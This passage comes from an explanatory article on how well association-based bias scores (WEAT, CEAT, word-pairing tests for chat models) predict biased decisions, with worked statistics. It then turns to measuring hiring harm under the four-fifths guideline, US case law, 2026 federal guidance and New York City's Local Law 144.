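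Orgad and colleagues also froze the language model they had trained on balanced occupation data and trained a new final classifier on the original data. The correlation between the recall gap and women's share rose from 0.32 to 0.70, close to its original level. The first system had become less biased, but the model's vectors still contained information that a new classifier could use to bring the bias back. Anyone who plans to reuse a model for other tasks therefore has good reason to examine its vectors as well as its task results, though in this study the probe was a much better guide than CEAT.

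### The data behind the two measures

CEAT may have done poorly because Orgad and colleagues computed it on text from outside the task, whereas they ran the probe on the task's own test data. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tested how much the choice of text matters for the probe. The probe explained 57% of the variation in the sufficiency gap when they ran it on the occupation data, but 2.5% when they ran it on WinoBias sentences, with the same models and the same gap. They didn't repeat this test with CEAT, so it is unclear how much better CEAT would do on the task's own text.

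The task measure can change just as much. Orgad and Belinkov evaluated one occupation classifier on the original test set and on versions with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The correlation between the precision gap and women's share of the occupation was 0.71 on the original set and −0.89 on a version balanced by dropping biographies.

The reason is that precision depends on how common each occupation is in each group. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of nurses, whether they are men or women, and wrongly labels 1% of other people as nurses. The test set has 900 female nurses, 100 male nurses, and 10,000 other people of each gender. Then

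precision for women = 720/(720 + 100) = 0.88

precision for men = 80/(80 + 100) = 0.44

With 500 nurses of each gender, precision would be 0.80 for both. The gap of 0.44 comes entirely from the makeup of the test set. If the classifier also labelled too many women as nurses, precision would be lower for women than for men on the balanced set, but could still be higher for women on the original set.

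This complicates every study that uses precision gaps. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call an equal-precision requirement "predictive parity", but the formula in their appendix describes equal false positive rates. The classifier in the example has equal false positive rates for men and women but very unequal precision. A correlation between WEAT and "application bias" can therefore depend on whether the researcher compares precision or false positive rates, and on which test set they use.

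### Strong correlations in image retrieval

Correlations are much higher in models that place images and text in the same space. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested BLIP-2 and two versions of CLIP, without further training, on retrieval, which means finding the texts closest to an image or the images closest to a text.

A typical analysis used 1,000 portraits of Black women, including computer-made blends of photographs, and had four steps.

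1. Compute a WEFAT value for each portrait, using 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words in neutral sentences.
2. Retrieve the 500 closest sentences for each portrait from a collection built from about 20,000 words.
3. Average the human pleasantness ratings of the words in those sentences.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the WEFAT values and the average ratings across the 1,000 portraits.

Across 114 such analyses, covering six groups defined by race and gender, the average correlation was 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Forty-two of these analyses were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant images retrieve pleasant words. The four experiments on social bias had averages of 0.81, 0.78, 0.91 and 0.78, so leaving out the baselines changes the overall average little. Some individual correlations were much lower, such as 0.51 for Asian men in one BLIP-2 analysis.

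High correlations are unsurprising here because both measures use the same cosines. The WEFAT value shows whether a portrait is closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, and retrieval selects the words closest to the portrait. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the relationship isn't trivial because the correlations differ between groups. They do differ, but the shared cosines alone would still produce some correlation.

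The data points in each correlation are also portraits from one group in one model. The correlation therefore shows that portraits with lower WEFAT values retrieve less pleasant words, but not that a model with a larger effect size treats two groups more unequally.

The same limit applies to the finding that bias "propagates" more in larger models. For portraits of White women, the correlation was 0.78 in the smaller CLIP model and 0.88 in the larger one. A higher correlation means the WEFAT value predicts the retrieved words more consistently, which could happen even if the larger model had smaller differences between groups.

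The study supports using association scores for systems that rank items by cosine similarity, such as an image search engine. The scores are less closely linked to a system's bias when developers train the model further for a task. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues cite two earlier studies on this point. Steed and others (2022) found that reducing intrinsic bias before such training did little to prevent discriminatory results. Cabello and others (2023) found that the intrinsic and extrinsic biases of vision-language models did not consistently correlate after training for a task.

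### Correlation with accuracy instead of bias

In a larger study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP models. The "downstream performance" in the title is performance on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, not differences in how the models treat groups, so the study is not evidence about harm.

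The table shows the significant correlations between effect size and performance. All the tests use pleasant and unpleasant attributes, and the range covers different combinations of images and text.

| Target sets | Significant correlations with performance |
|---|---|
| Instruments / weapons | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Flowers / insects | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| European Americans / African Americans | 0.35 (images only) |
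| Women / men | −0.51 and −0.27 |

Better models had larger effect sizes for flowers and instruments, probably because they represent these concepts more accurately. For social groups, most correlations with performance were not significant. In the gender test, a positive effect size links women with pleasantness, so the negative correlations mean that better models associated men relatively more with pleasantness.

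These results complicate comparisons between models. If a newer model has a larger effect size, it may have learned a stereotype more strongly, or it may represent the test items with less noise. The known-answer tests on flowers and instruments can help an auditor distinguish these explanations.

### Which question each study answers

What a correlation can show depends on what differs between its data points.

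| Study | What differs between the data points | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Altered versions of an embedding | Does lowering the score reduce bias? |
| Katô and Miyao | Altered versions of an embedding | Does lowering the score reduce bias? |
| Orgad and colleagues | Training data and random seeds for one model | Does the score fall when bias in the task falls? |
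| Cao and colleagues | Language models | Does the score rank models? |
| Delobelle and colleagues | Language models | Does the score rank models? |
| Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues | Images or texts within one model | Does an item's score predict what it retrieves? |
| Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues | CLIP models | Does the score follow accuracy? |

Lowering the effect size can reduce bias when the test words closely match the task, as in coreference, but an auditor can't assume that it will. There is less evidence on ranking models. The two most relevant studies cover only 19 and five models, and neither gives good reason to choose a model by its effect size. The studies also predate prompted chat models, which raise further questions about what to score.

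None of the designs in the table directly tests whether a large effect size in one model indicates harm in one system. Even a strong correlation wouldn't be enough to show this. If effect sizes and task gaps had a Pearson correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the gaps around their predicted values would still be 44% of their overall standard deviation. An auditor would also need data from similar systems doing the same task to know how large a gap to expect at a given effect size.

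A biased embedding may not produce the expected harm. In their Spanish hate-speech experiment, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made embeddings associate women more closely with unpleasant words, but systems using them still detected hate speech against women more easily than other hate speech. They suggest that the training tweets about women may have contained clearer signs of abuse, such as specific slurs.

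Orgad and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the effect size alone can't predict how biased an application will be. In one experiment, they left RoBERTa's vectors unchanged and trained only the final occupation classifier, using either the original data or balanced data. The system trained on balanced data was less biased on several measures, even though any effect size computed from the vectors would be the same for both systems.

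## Association scores for chat models

Auditors often cannot access a chat model's vectors. The companies behind many of the best-known models provide only the answers, and any embeddings they sell come from a separate model. Researchers have therefore turned the association test into a question that a chat model can answer in words.

### Pairing words with names

The most influential version is the LLM Word Association Test, which Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, and must write one of the names after each word. In the career test, the list has seven family words, such as "home" and "wedding", and seven career words, such as "office" and "salary". Bai and colleagues adapted 21 such tests from published IATs on race, gender,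 religion and health.

The printed formula for the score is

score = (family words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (career words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) − 1

The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype for every word and −1 if it reverses the stereotype for every word. Suppose it gives Julia three family words and one career word, and Ben the other ten. Then

3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35

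Bai and colleagues use the same answers as an example but get 0.29, because they divide by the length of each list instead:

3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29

The second version is better. It is Julia's share of the family words (43%) minus her share of the career words (14%), which is easy to explain. It also gives a sensible result of 0 if Julia gets all fourteen words, whereas the printed formula would require dividing zero by zero for Ben.

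Unlike a raw difference in cosines, this score has meaningful units, so there is little reason to standardise it. But a high score in one run doesn't show a strong association. In Bai and colleagues' supplement, Claude 3 Opus averages 0.057 over 50 runs of the test of Hispanic names, with a 95% interval from −0.219 to 0.333. An interval that wide is possible only if nearly every run scored close to 1 or −1. The model apparently gave one name almost all the pleasant words and the other almost all the unpleasant ones, but the name that got the pleasant words changed from run to run.

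One explanation is that a chat model writes its answer in order, so each pairing can influence the next. After pairing three pleasant words with one name, the model is likely to pair a fourth with it. The fourteen or sixteen pairings in an answer are therefore not independent. An auditor should treat the whole answer as one observation and plot the scores of all the runs.

### What counts as one observation

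Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes, with four versions of the prompt and 50 runs of each, for a total of 33,600 answers. They compared the average score with zero, treating every answer as a separate case, and got a t statistic (the average divided by its standard error) of 76.39. Dividing it by the square root of 33,600 gives a Cohen's d of 0.42, which is less than a "medium" effect. The t statistic is so large mainly because there are so many answers.

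The right number of cases depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the cases are | Number in the study |
|---|---|---|
| This model tends to answer this prompt in a biased way | Runs | 50 |
| The result doesn't depend on the version of the prompt | Versions | 4 |
| The model follows stereotypes in general | Stereotypes | 21 |
| Chat models in general follow stereotypes | Models | 8 |

Repeating a prompt helps only with the first claim. Suppose a model's average score is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between runs. With 50 runs, t is 0.9 and the result is not significant. With 5,000 runs, t is 8.8 and the p-value is tiny, but the result still concerns one model and one prompt. (The 50 runs in this study are not exact repeats, because each one shuffles the words and can draw different names, so they also cover some of the variation between names.)

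The uncertainty depends heavily on what we count as a case. With the original prompt, the average score over all models and stereotypes is 0.243, and the supplement gives a 95% interval from 0.230 to 0.256. If we treat the eight models' averages as the cases, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.37, which is about ten times as wide but still clearly above zero. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because the eight models come from only three families.

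Changing the prompt can matter more than changing the model. The table shows scores on the career test.

| Model | Original prompt | First variation | Second variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

An auditor would find almost no career stereotype in Llama 2 using only the original prompt, but a strong one using the second variation.

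Results also changed between a pilot in the winter of 2023–24 and the main study that spring. GPT-4's score for Hispanic names fell from 0.89 to almost exactly zero. Its score for Arab and Muslim names fell from 0.56, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.57, to −1 in every run. Either GPT-4 completely reversed the stereotype in all 50 runs or the scoring went wrong. In both cases, the narrow pilot interval did not predict the main study's result.

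### How steady answers inflate Cohen's d

An auditor can compute Cohen's d for a chat model by dividing the average score by the standard deviation between runs. The result depends heavily on how much the answers vary. In the test that pairs "black" and "white" with weapons and harmless objects, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus have nearly the same average score, 0.66 and 0.65. The published intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.44 and 0.19, so d is about 1.5 for GPT-4 and 3.4 for Claude. Claude's d is higher because its answers varied less, even though they were no more stereotyped on average.

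Auditors can change this consistency through the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it has learned, while at 0 it nearly always takes the most likely word. Lowering the temperature usually reduces the standard deviation, which raises d even if the average score stays the same. When Bai and colleagues tried Llama 3 at a temperature of 0, its answers did not change, which made repeated queries "meaningless". The standard deviation is then zero and d is undefined. GPT-4's scores barely varied even at a temperature of 1 when it paired "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words, with an average of 0.998 and an interval from 0.998 to 0.998.

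Jessica Hullman (2024) argues in a blog post, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, that the effect size depends on whether the variance is taken over prompts, rounds of fine-tuning (further training to adjust a model's behaviour) or models. Researchers have no agreed standard for this choice, so it isn't hard to find a large effect. An audit should therefore report the score itself, from −1 to 1, and separate standard deviations between runs, between versions of the prompt and between names.

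### From pairings to decisions

Bai and colleagues also built a decision task for each stereotype. In the career version, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then assigns one of them to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. A decision counts as 1 if it disadvantages the marginalised group and 0 if it does the opposite, so an unbiased model would average 0.5.

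Across the eight models, the average was significantly above 0.5, with a t statistic of 36.25 from 26,529 decisions. (The models refused about a fifth of the requests.) If every decision counts as 0 or 1, the t statistic and the number of decisions imply an average of about 0.61. The effect is clear, but much weaker than the near-perfect sorting in some of the pairing tests.

Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 both tasks in one prompt to check whether pairings predict decisions. They found that a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. This figure applies to the odds, not the probability, although they describe it as an increase in the "chance". If half of the decisions were discriminatory at a score of 0, the share at a score of 1 would be 73%.

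Putting both tasks in one prompt is a serious weakness. GPT-4 had just written "Julia" next to "wedding" when it had to choose somebody for the wedding workshop, so the correlation could come from consistency within one answer. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks to pair each score with a decision, as a psychologist would for each participant. An auditor could test whether consistency explains the correlation by inserting a finished list with the pairings reversed. If the decisions then reversed too, they would depend on the text in the prompt at least as much as on any lasting association in the model.

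The two tasks also use the same groups and words. The supplement acknowledges this and says the correlation serves "primarily as a sanity check". The correlation does not show how well the score predicts other kinds of decisions.

The bias was also smaller when GPT-4 did not have to compare two people. In a separate experiment, it wrote one profile and answered yes or no, approving of women studying science 91% of the time and the humanities 100% of the time. In the paired version, one person has to get the science course and the other the humanities course, so even a slight preference can decide every case.

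### Chilean surnames

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) separates the two measurements using Chilean surnames, some of which are linked to wealthy families and neighbourhoods in Santiago. It compares ten elite surnames with ten common ones, and includes ten rare surnames to check that the models weren't simply reacting to unusual names.

For the association measure, the model was given only a person's surname and divided 100 probability points among possible answers about their university or school. The score was the number of points it gave to high-status answers. For the decision measure, the model scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each applicant appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name, while the rest of the profile stayed the same.

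The table shows the difference between elite and common surnames on each measure. The last column reports an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is reliably smaller than a limit set in advance, here 0.10 standard deviations in either direction.

| Model | Association, points | Decision, score points | Decision, standard deviations | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | −0.01 | 0.00 | Yes |
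| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.05 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.07 | 0.00 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −1.37 | −0.05 | Not shown |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.54 | 0.03 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.03 | −0.02 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Not shown |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −1.27 | −0.03 | Not shown |

Gemini and Claude had the strongest associations and almost no difference in their decisions. Llama had one of the weakest associations and the only significant difference in decisions, though a small one.

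Standardising is more useful here than in the word-pairing test. Dividing the raw effects by the standardised ones gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for Llama and 28 for GPT-5.4 Mini, so Llama apparently used a much narrower range of scores, which standardising corrects for. The denominator appears to reflect differences between applicants rather than randomness in repeated answers, so the standardised value measures how much a surname matters compared with everything else in a profile.

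The correlation between association and decision was 0.20 across the eight models. This is weak evidence by itself, because with eight cases the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The correlation was 0.07 across 80 combinations of surname pair and model, but these are not independent cases, because the same ten pairs appear in every model. A correlation also can't be high when one of the measures hardly varies. The equivalence tests are better evidence, because they show directly that five models had strong or moderate associations but very small effects on decisions.

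Whether an effect counts as "very small" depends on the limit used. If a programme accepts the top 10% of applicants and scores are normally distributed, an advantage of 0.10 standard deviations would raise a group's acceptance rate to about 11.9%. The estimates for the five models are well below 0.10, at 0.03 or less.

The study has other limits. Most of its decision prompts gave the model relevant evidence about each applicant and explicit weights for scoring it, so a surname had little chance of affecting the decision. A version without the weights also showed no reliable advantage for elite surnames. Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs and test an English version, but dropped both when spending passed a preset limit of $6.75.

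These results are compatible with those of Bai and colleagues. In the workshop task, the model has only two names and profiles it has just invented, and it must treat the two people differently. In the Chilean study, it has relevant evidence and scores each applicant separately. Together the studies suggest that associations influence decisions mainly when better information is missing, but neither study varied the amount of evidence while keeping everything else the same. BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, includes each question both with too little information to answer it and with enough, to test whether models rely on stereotypes when information is missing. However, it has no separate association score to compare with the answers.

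### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether this changes the word-association score. They used 15 of the 21 stereotypes, ran each 50 times, and divided by the length of the lists.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
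|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing because it compares the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. The GPT row compares two models, which may also differ in ways other than reasoning. For Llama, which has no reasoning mode, Apsel and Jones added an instruction to reason step by step.

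They also report a highly significant reduction for all four families together (t = 10.9), but this test again treats runs as cases. With the four families as cases, t is about 1.8 and p about 0.17, so the study shows that reasoning lowers the score in some models but not that it does so in general.

A second experiment used words without a social meaning. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral by themselves, but "cause" often appears near words such as "damage", and "restore" near words such as "peace". Without reasoning, the models tended to pair words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning didn't significantly change this in any model family, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning draws on values from the models' training, which cover social stereotypes but not words like "cause".

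Reasoning may make Claude and GPT less biased in general, or it may only make them recognise a sensitive question and give a more acceptable answer. Apsel and Jones acknowledge both possibilities, and they didn't test any decisions. An auditor should state whether reasoning was on and shouldn't apply a score from one mode to the other.

### Job postings and recruiters

In the recruitment audit by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, the WEAT effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 came from embedding models, not from the chat models that rated the candidates. The effect size failed to predict the ratings in two comparisons, one of which separated job titles from descriptions. With Google's embedding model, the effect size was 1.42 for titles and 1.01 for descriptions, so titles would be expected to matter more. But when the recruiter models received only the titles, neither women's nor men's ratings differed significantly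 between competitive and cooperative postings. When they received only the descriptions, women scored 0.69 points lower for the competitive postings, on a scale from 1 to 10.

In the second comparison, the chat models played job seekers instead of recruiters and rated their own interest in the same postings. When playing women, they rated their interest at 8.35 for competitive postings and 8.47 for cooperative ones. The WEAT effect sizes were the same as before because the postings hadn't changed, but the difference for women had almost disappeared.

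### Hidden bias or knowledge of stereotypes

One interpretation of a high association score is that it reveals a bias that polite answers and refusals hide. GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked enough information on 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, yet it sorted words by race almost perfectly. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) found that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly paired positive words with "cisgender" and negative ones with "transgender", in both English and Spanish. In the Chilean study, GPT-5.4 Mini always declined to guess a person's status from a surname when allowed to, but gave elite surnames 41 more points when it had to answer.

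The other interpretation is that the score measures knowledge. A model trained on human writing learns which stereotypes people hold, and a prompt that forces it to match "wedding" and "office" with Julia and Ben gives it little other information to use. Chilean surnames carry information about social class, so a model that assigns more points to an elite surname may be making a reasonable estimate. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT also identified the bias in its own word pairings when prompted to consider whether it could be wrong. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model with a score of zero, because it might be unable to detect stereotypes.

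Both interpretations can be true of the same model. GPT-5.4 Mini's refusals did hide an association, but its decisions showed no significant advantage for elite surnames. Auditors need to know whether the association influences decisions, and a high score can occur either way, much as in the correlation studies on embeddings.

An experiment could distinguish bias from mere knowledge of stereotypes by measuring associations and decisions in separate conversations, for many stereotypes and several models. If the score reveals a bias that guides behaviour, stereotypes with higher scores should produce larger gaps in decisions, at least when the model has little other evidence. If it measures only knowledge, it should match the model's answers about which stereotypes people commonly hold and be unrelated to the gaps. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% power requires about 85 independent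 cases.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by changing the score and checking whether the decisions change too. Claude Opus 4.1 is an easy place to start, because turning on its reasoning lowered the score by 0.41. If its decisions were equally biased in both modes, the lower score would be a poor sign of fairer treatment. If the gaps in decisions also shrank, that would support the first interpretation but not prove it, because reasoning could improve the decisions directly. To rule that out, researchers could fine-tune a model only on balanced word pairings, then test it on decisions that share none of those words.

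## Measuring harm and reporting an audit

Finding that men's names are closer to career words than women's names are shows an association in the model. To claim harm, an auditor also has to name a use for the model and the people it affects, show that a decision or output differs between groups, and explain how that difference hurts someone. A WEAT effect size of 1.4 is therefore not enough to conclude that an embedding harms women. A complete claim would be that a company screens applicants with the embedding and women get fewer interviews than equally qualified men, which the auditor would still have to prove.

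Any of these links can be missing. A company may use the vectors only to sort spare-parts catalogues. A model may have a strong association and still make nearly equal decisions, as most of the models in the Chilean surname study did. Outputs can also differ between groups without harming anyone, as when a health app sends reminders about cervical screening mostly to women.

### Unequal shares and demeaning portrayals

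Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system gives one group less of something valuable, such as jobs or loans. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a stereotyped or degrading way, even if nobody loses a job as a result. Representational harm is less clearly defined. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, call it "nebulous" and note that researchers have used the term for anything from misrepresentation and denigration to poor performance for some users.

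An association score is closest to direct evidence of a demeaning portrayal when a system ranks the output people see by cosine similarity, as some image searches do. The auditor should still look at the results page, because users see only the top few images, and a small shift in average cosines may not change which images rank at the top.

The score is much less direct evidence of harm in allocation. Nobody sees the vectors inside a résumé screener, and an association matters only if it changes who gets an interview, so a high score is a reason to test the screener's decisions.

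### When a small difference has large consequences

A standardised difference can misrepresent the harm even when an auditor has measured the decisions or the scores behind them. Suppose a screening tool's scores are normally distributed in two groups with the same standard deviation, and the group means differ by a Cohen's d of 0.2 ("small" by Cohen's labels). The employer interviews everybody above a cut-off.

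A cut-off that selects 10% of the higher-scoring group lies 1.28 standard deviations above that group's mean and 1.48 above the other group's mean, so it selects 6.9% of the other group. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.069/0.10 = 0.69. If the cut-off selects half of the higher-scoring group, it selects 42% of the other, for a ratio of 0.84.

| Higher group selected | Other group selected | Ratio | Places lost per 1,000 applicants in the other group |
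|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 | 4 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 | 31 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 | 79 |
| 90% | 86.0% | 0.96 | 40 |

The effect size d is 0.2 in every row. The ratio is worst when the employer is most selective, but the number of people who lose a place is highest when the employer selects about half. In the last row the ratio looks harmless, yet 14% of the other group are rejected, compared with 10% of the higher-scoring group. An auditor therefore needs to know the cut-off and should report both rates as well as their ratio.

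A large difference can also do little harm. If the scores differed by a d of 1 but the employer interviewed everybody and ignored the scores afterwards, nobody would lose anything.

A WEAT effect size can't take the place of d in this calculation, because it describes words and not applicants.

### The four-fifths guideline

US employment law has long used ratios like those in the table. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The same d of 0.2 would give a ratio below four-fifths at a 10% selection rate and above it at 50%.

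The guideline is a rule of thumb, and it works badly with small numbers. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.60. Hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.80. Under the Guidelines, a larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on few people and isn't statistically significant, while a smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

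The result also depends on which applicants the auditor groups together. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. A tool selects 60 Black and 40 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 20 Black and 40 white applicants for the finance job. The overall selection rate is 40% for both groups, so the ratio is 1, but the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.50.

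*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere found this pattern in 4 million applications to 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's system. When they applied the guideline to each position separately, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool put their group at a disadvantage. The averages over all positions had hidden this. About 40,000 more applications would have moved forward if the tool had advanced these candidates at the same rate as the most favoured group. An auditor who splits the data by position should also test each gap for significance, because some ratios will fall below 0.8 by chance where few people applied.

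A low ratio doesn't settle whether an employer broke the law. Under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, a disparate-impact case has three steps. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

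### Statistical and practical significance in court

In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the US Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make chance an unlikely explanation. Courts later applied this test to hiring. The test measures how far the number of people selected is from the number expected by chance. Readers of bias audits can confuse this measure with Cohen's d, but unlike d, it grows with the number of applicants when the selection rates stay the same. If an employer selects 50% of 50,000 men and 49% of 50,000 women, the gap is 3.2 standard deviations, while d is only about 0.025.

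Some courts ask whether a gap is large enough to matter, as well as whether it is statistically significant. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 455 of 508 white candidates and 50 of 64 Black candidates passed a written police exam. The Black candidates' pass rate was 0.87 times the white candidates' rate, and the gap was 2.68 standard deviations. The appeals court didn't think the gap was large enough, partly because it would have lost statistical significance if two more Black candidates had passed.

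Another appeals court took the opposite view in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Roughly 99% of both Black and white police employees had passed a drug test, but the small difference was statistically significant, and the court refused to make practical significance a separate requirement. An auditor can't know which standard a court will apply, so it is safest to report the rates, their ratio, the number of people affected and a confidence interval, which let readers apply either one.

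### The federal guidelines in 2026

The Guidelines are close to losing much of their official support. In June 2026 the US Justice Department issued an opinion requested by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers towards race-based decisions. In its view, disparate impact should serve only to uncover likely intentional discrimination, and employers should only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

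The opinion doesn't change the statute. It lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quotes an employment lawyer who makes the same point about private lawsuits. But federal enforcement has shrunk. The EEOC had already decided to stop its disparate-impact investigations, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and the federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations on July 31.

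The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive rules in the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the government projected in its agenda a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review in October, but the EEOC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. The rescission would not bind the other agencies that adopted the Guidelines.

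An auditor can still use the four-fifths ratio to describe unequal selection, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the EEOC. But a report in 2026 shouldn't present 0.8 as a settled legal threshold.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has its own requirement, Local Law 144. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the City Council that employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Enforcement began in July 2023.

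For a tool that selects people, the department's rules require an independent auditor to divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample in place of the selection rate. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations, but not age or disability. A WEAT can't meet the requirement because it doesn't measure selection rates.

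The law sets no pass mark, so a company can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although such a ratio could still help somebody suing under another law. Using the median is also a weakness. In the example with a d of 0.2, with groups of equal size, 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the overall median, so the published ratio would be 0.85. If an employer used the same scores to interview only the top 10% of applicants, the ratio would be about 0.70.

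Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 was weak at first. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city department had found one. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

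The law remained in force in late 2026, and the department has since gained staff, money and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, expects more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decision-making among the targets. It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### The dispute over predicting people's behaviour

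Psychologists have argued for years about whether the IAT, the reaction-time test on which WEAT is modelled, predicts discrimination. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Greenwald, Poehlman, Uhlmann and Banaji found an average correlation of 0.236 between race IATs and measures of behaviour or judgement. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, found only 0.148. At those correlations, the IAT would account for 5.6% or 2.2% of the variance in the measures.

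Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (2015). They attributed most of the gap to the choice of studies, since Oswald and colleagues had included many correlations for which theory predicted no relationship. Their larger claim was that even a correlation of 0.148 could matter to society, because a small effect can affect many people at once or the same person repeatedly.

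The correlation is of little use for predicting how an individual will behave, and useless for deciding whether a particular manager discriminates. If both measures are jointly normal, about 55% of people with above-average IAT scores would also show above-average discrimination, compared with 45% of people with below-average scores.

Small gaps can still compound. Suppose a career has five promotion rounds, and 50% of men and 48% of women move up in each, so the ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.96. If the rounds are independent, 3.1% of men and 2.5% of women pass all five, and the ratio falls to 0.82.

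Oswald and colleagues replied in 2015 that the argument rested on hypothetical cases with untested assumptions. They were right that somebody has to show the effects persist outside the laboratory and build up instead of cancelling out. The promotion example has the same problem, because it assumes women are at a disadvantage in every round.

Later work hasn't shown the IAT to be a strong predictor of behaviour. Kurdi and colleagues (2019) combined 217 research reports covering about 36,000 participants, and found correlations that were small on average and varied widely between studies. Better-designed studies tended to find stronger correlations. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) reviewed 492 studies of attempts to change implicit measures. They found that many procedures changed the scores a little, but found little evidence that behaviour changed as a result.

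The argument that small biases add up over many decisions applies even more clearly to models than to people. A thousand managers have different habits, some of which cancel out, whereas one vendor's model can apply the same bias to every applicant at every company that uses it. The argument still requires a measured effect on decisions. A gap of 1 percentage point across a million applicants means 10,000 lost places, but an effect size for word vectors doesn't measure this gap, so it can't be used to calculate lost places.

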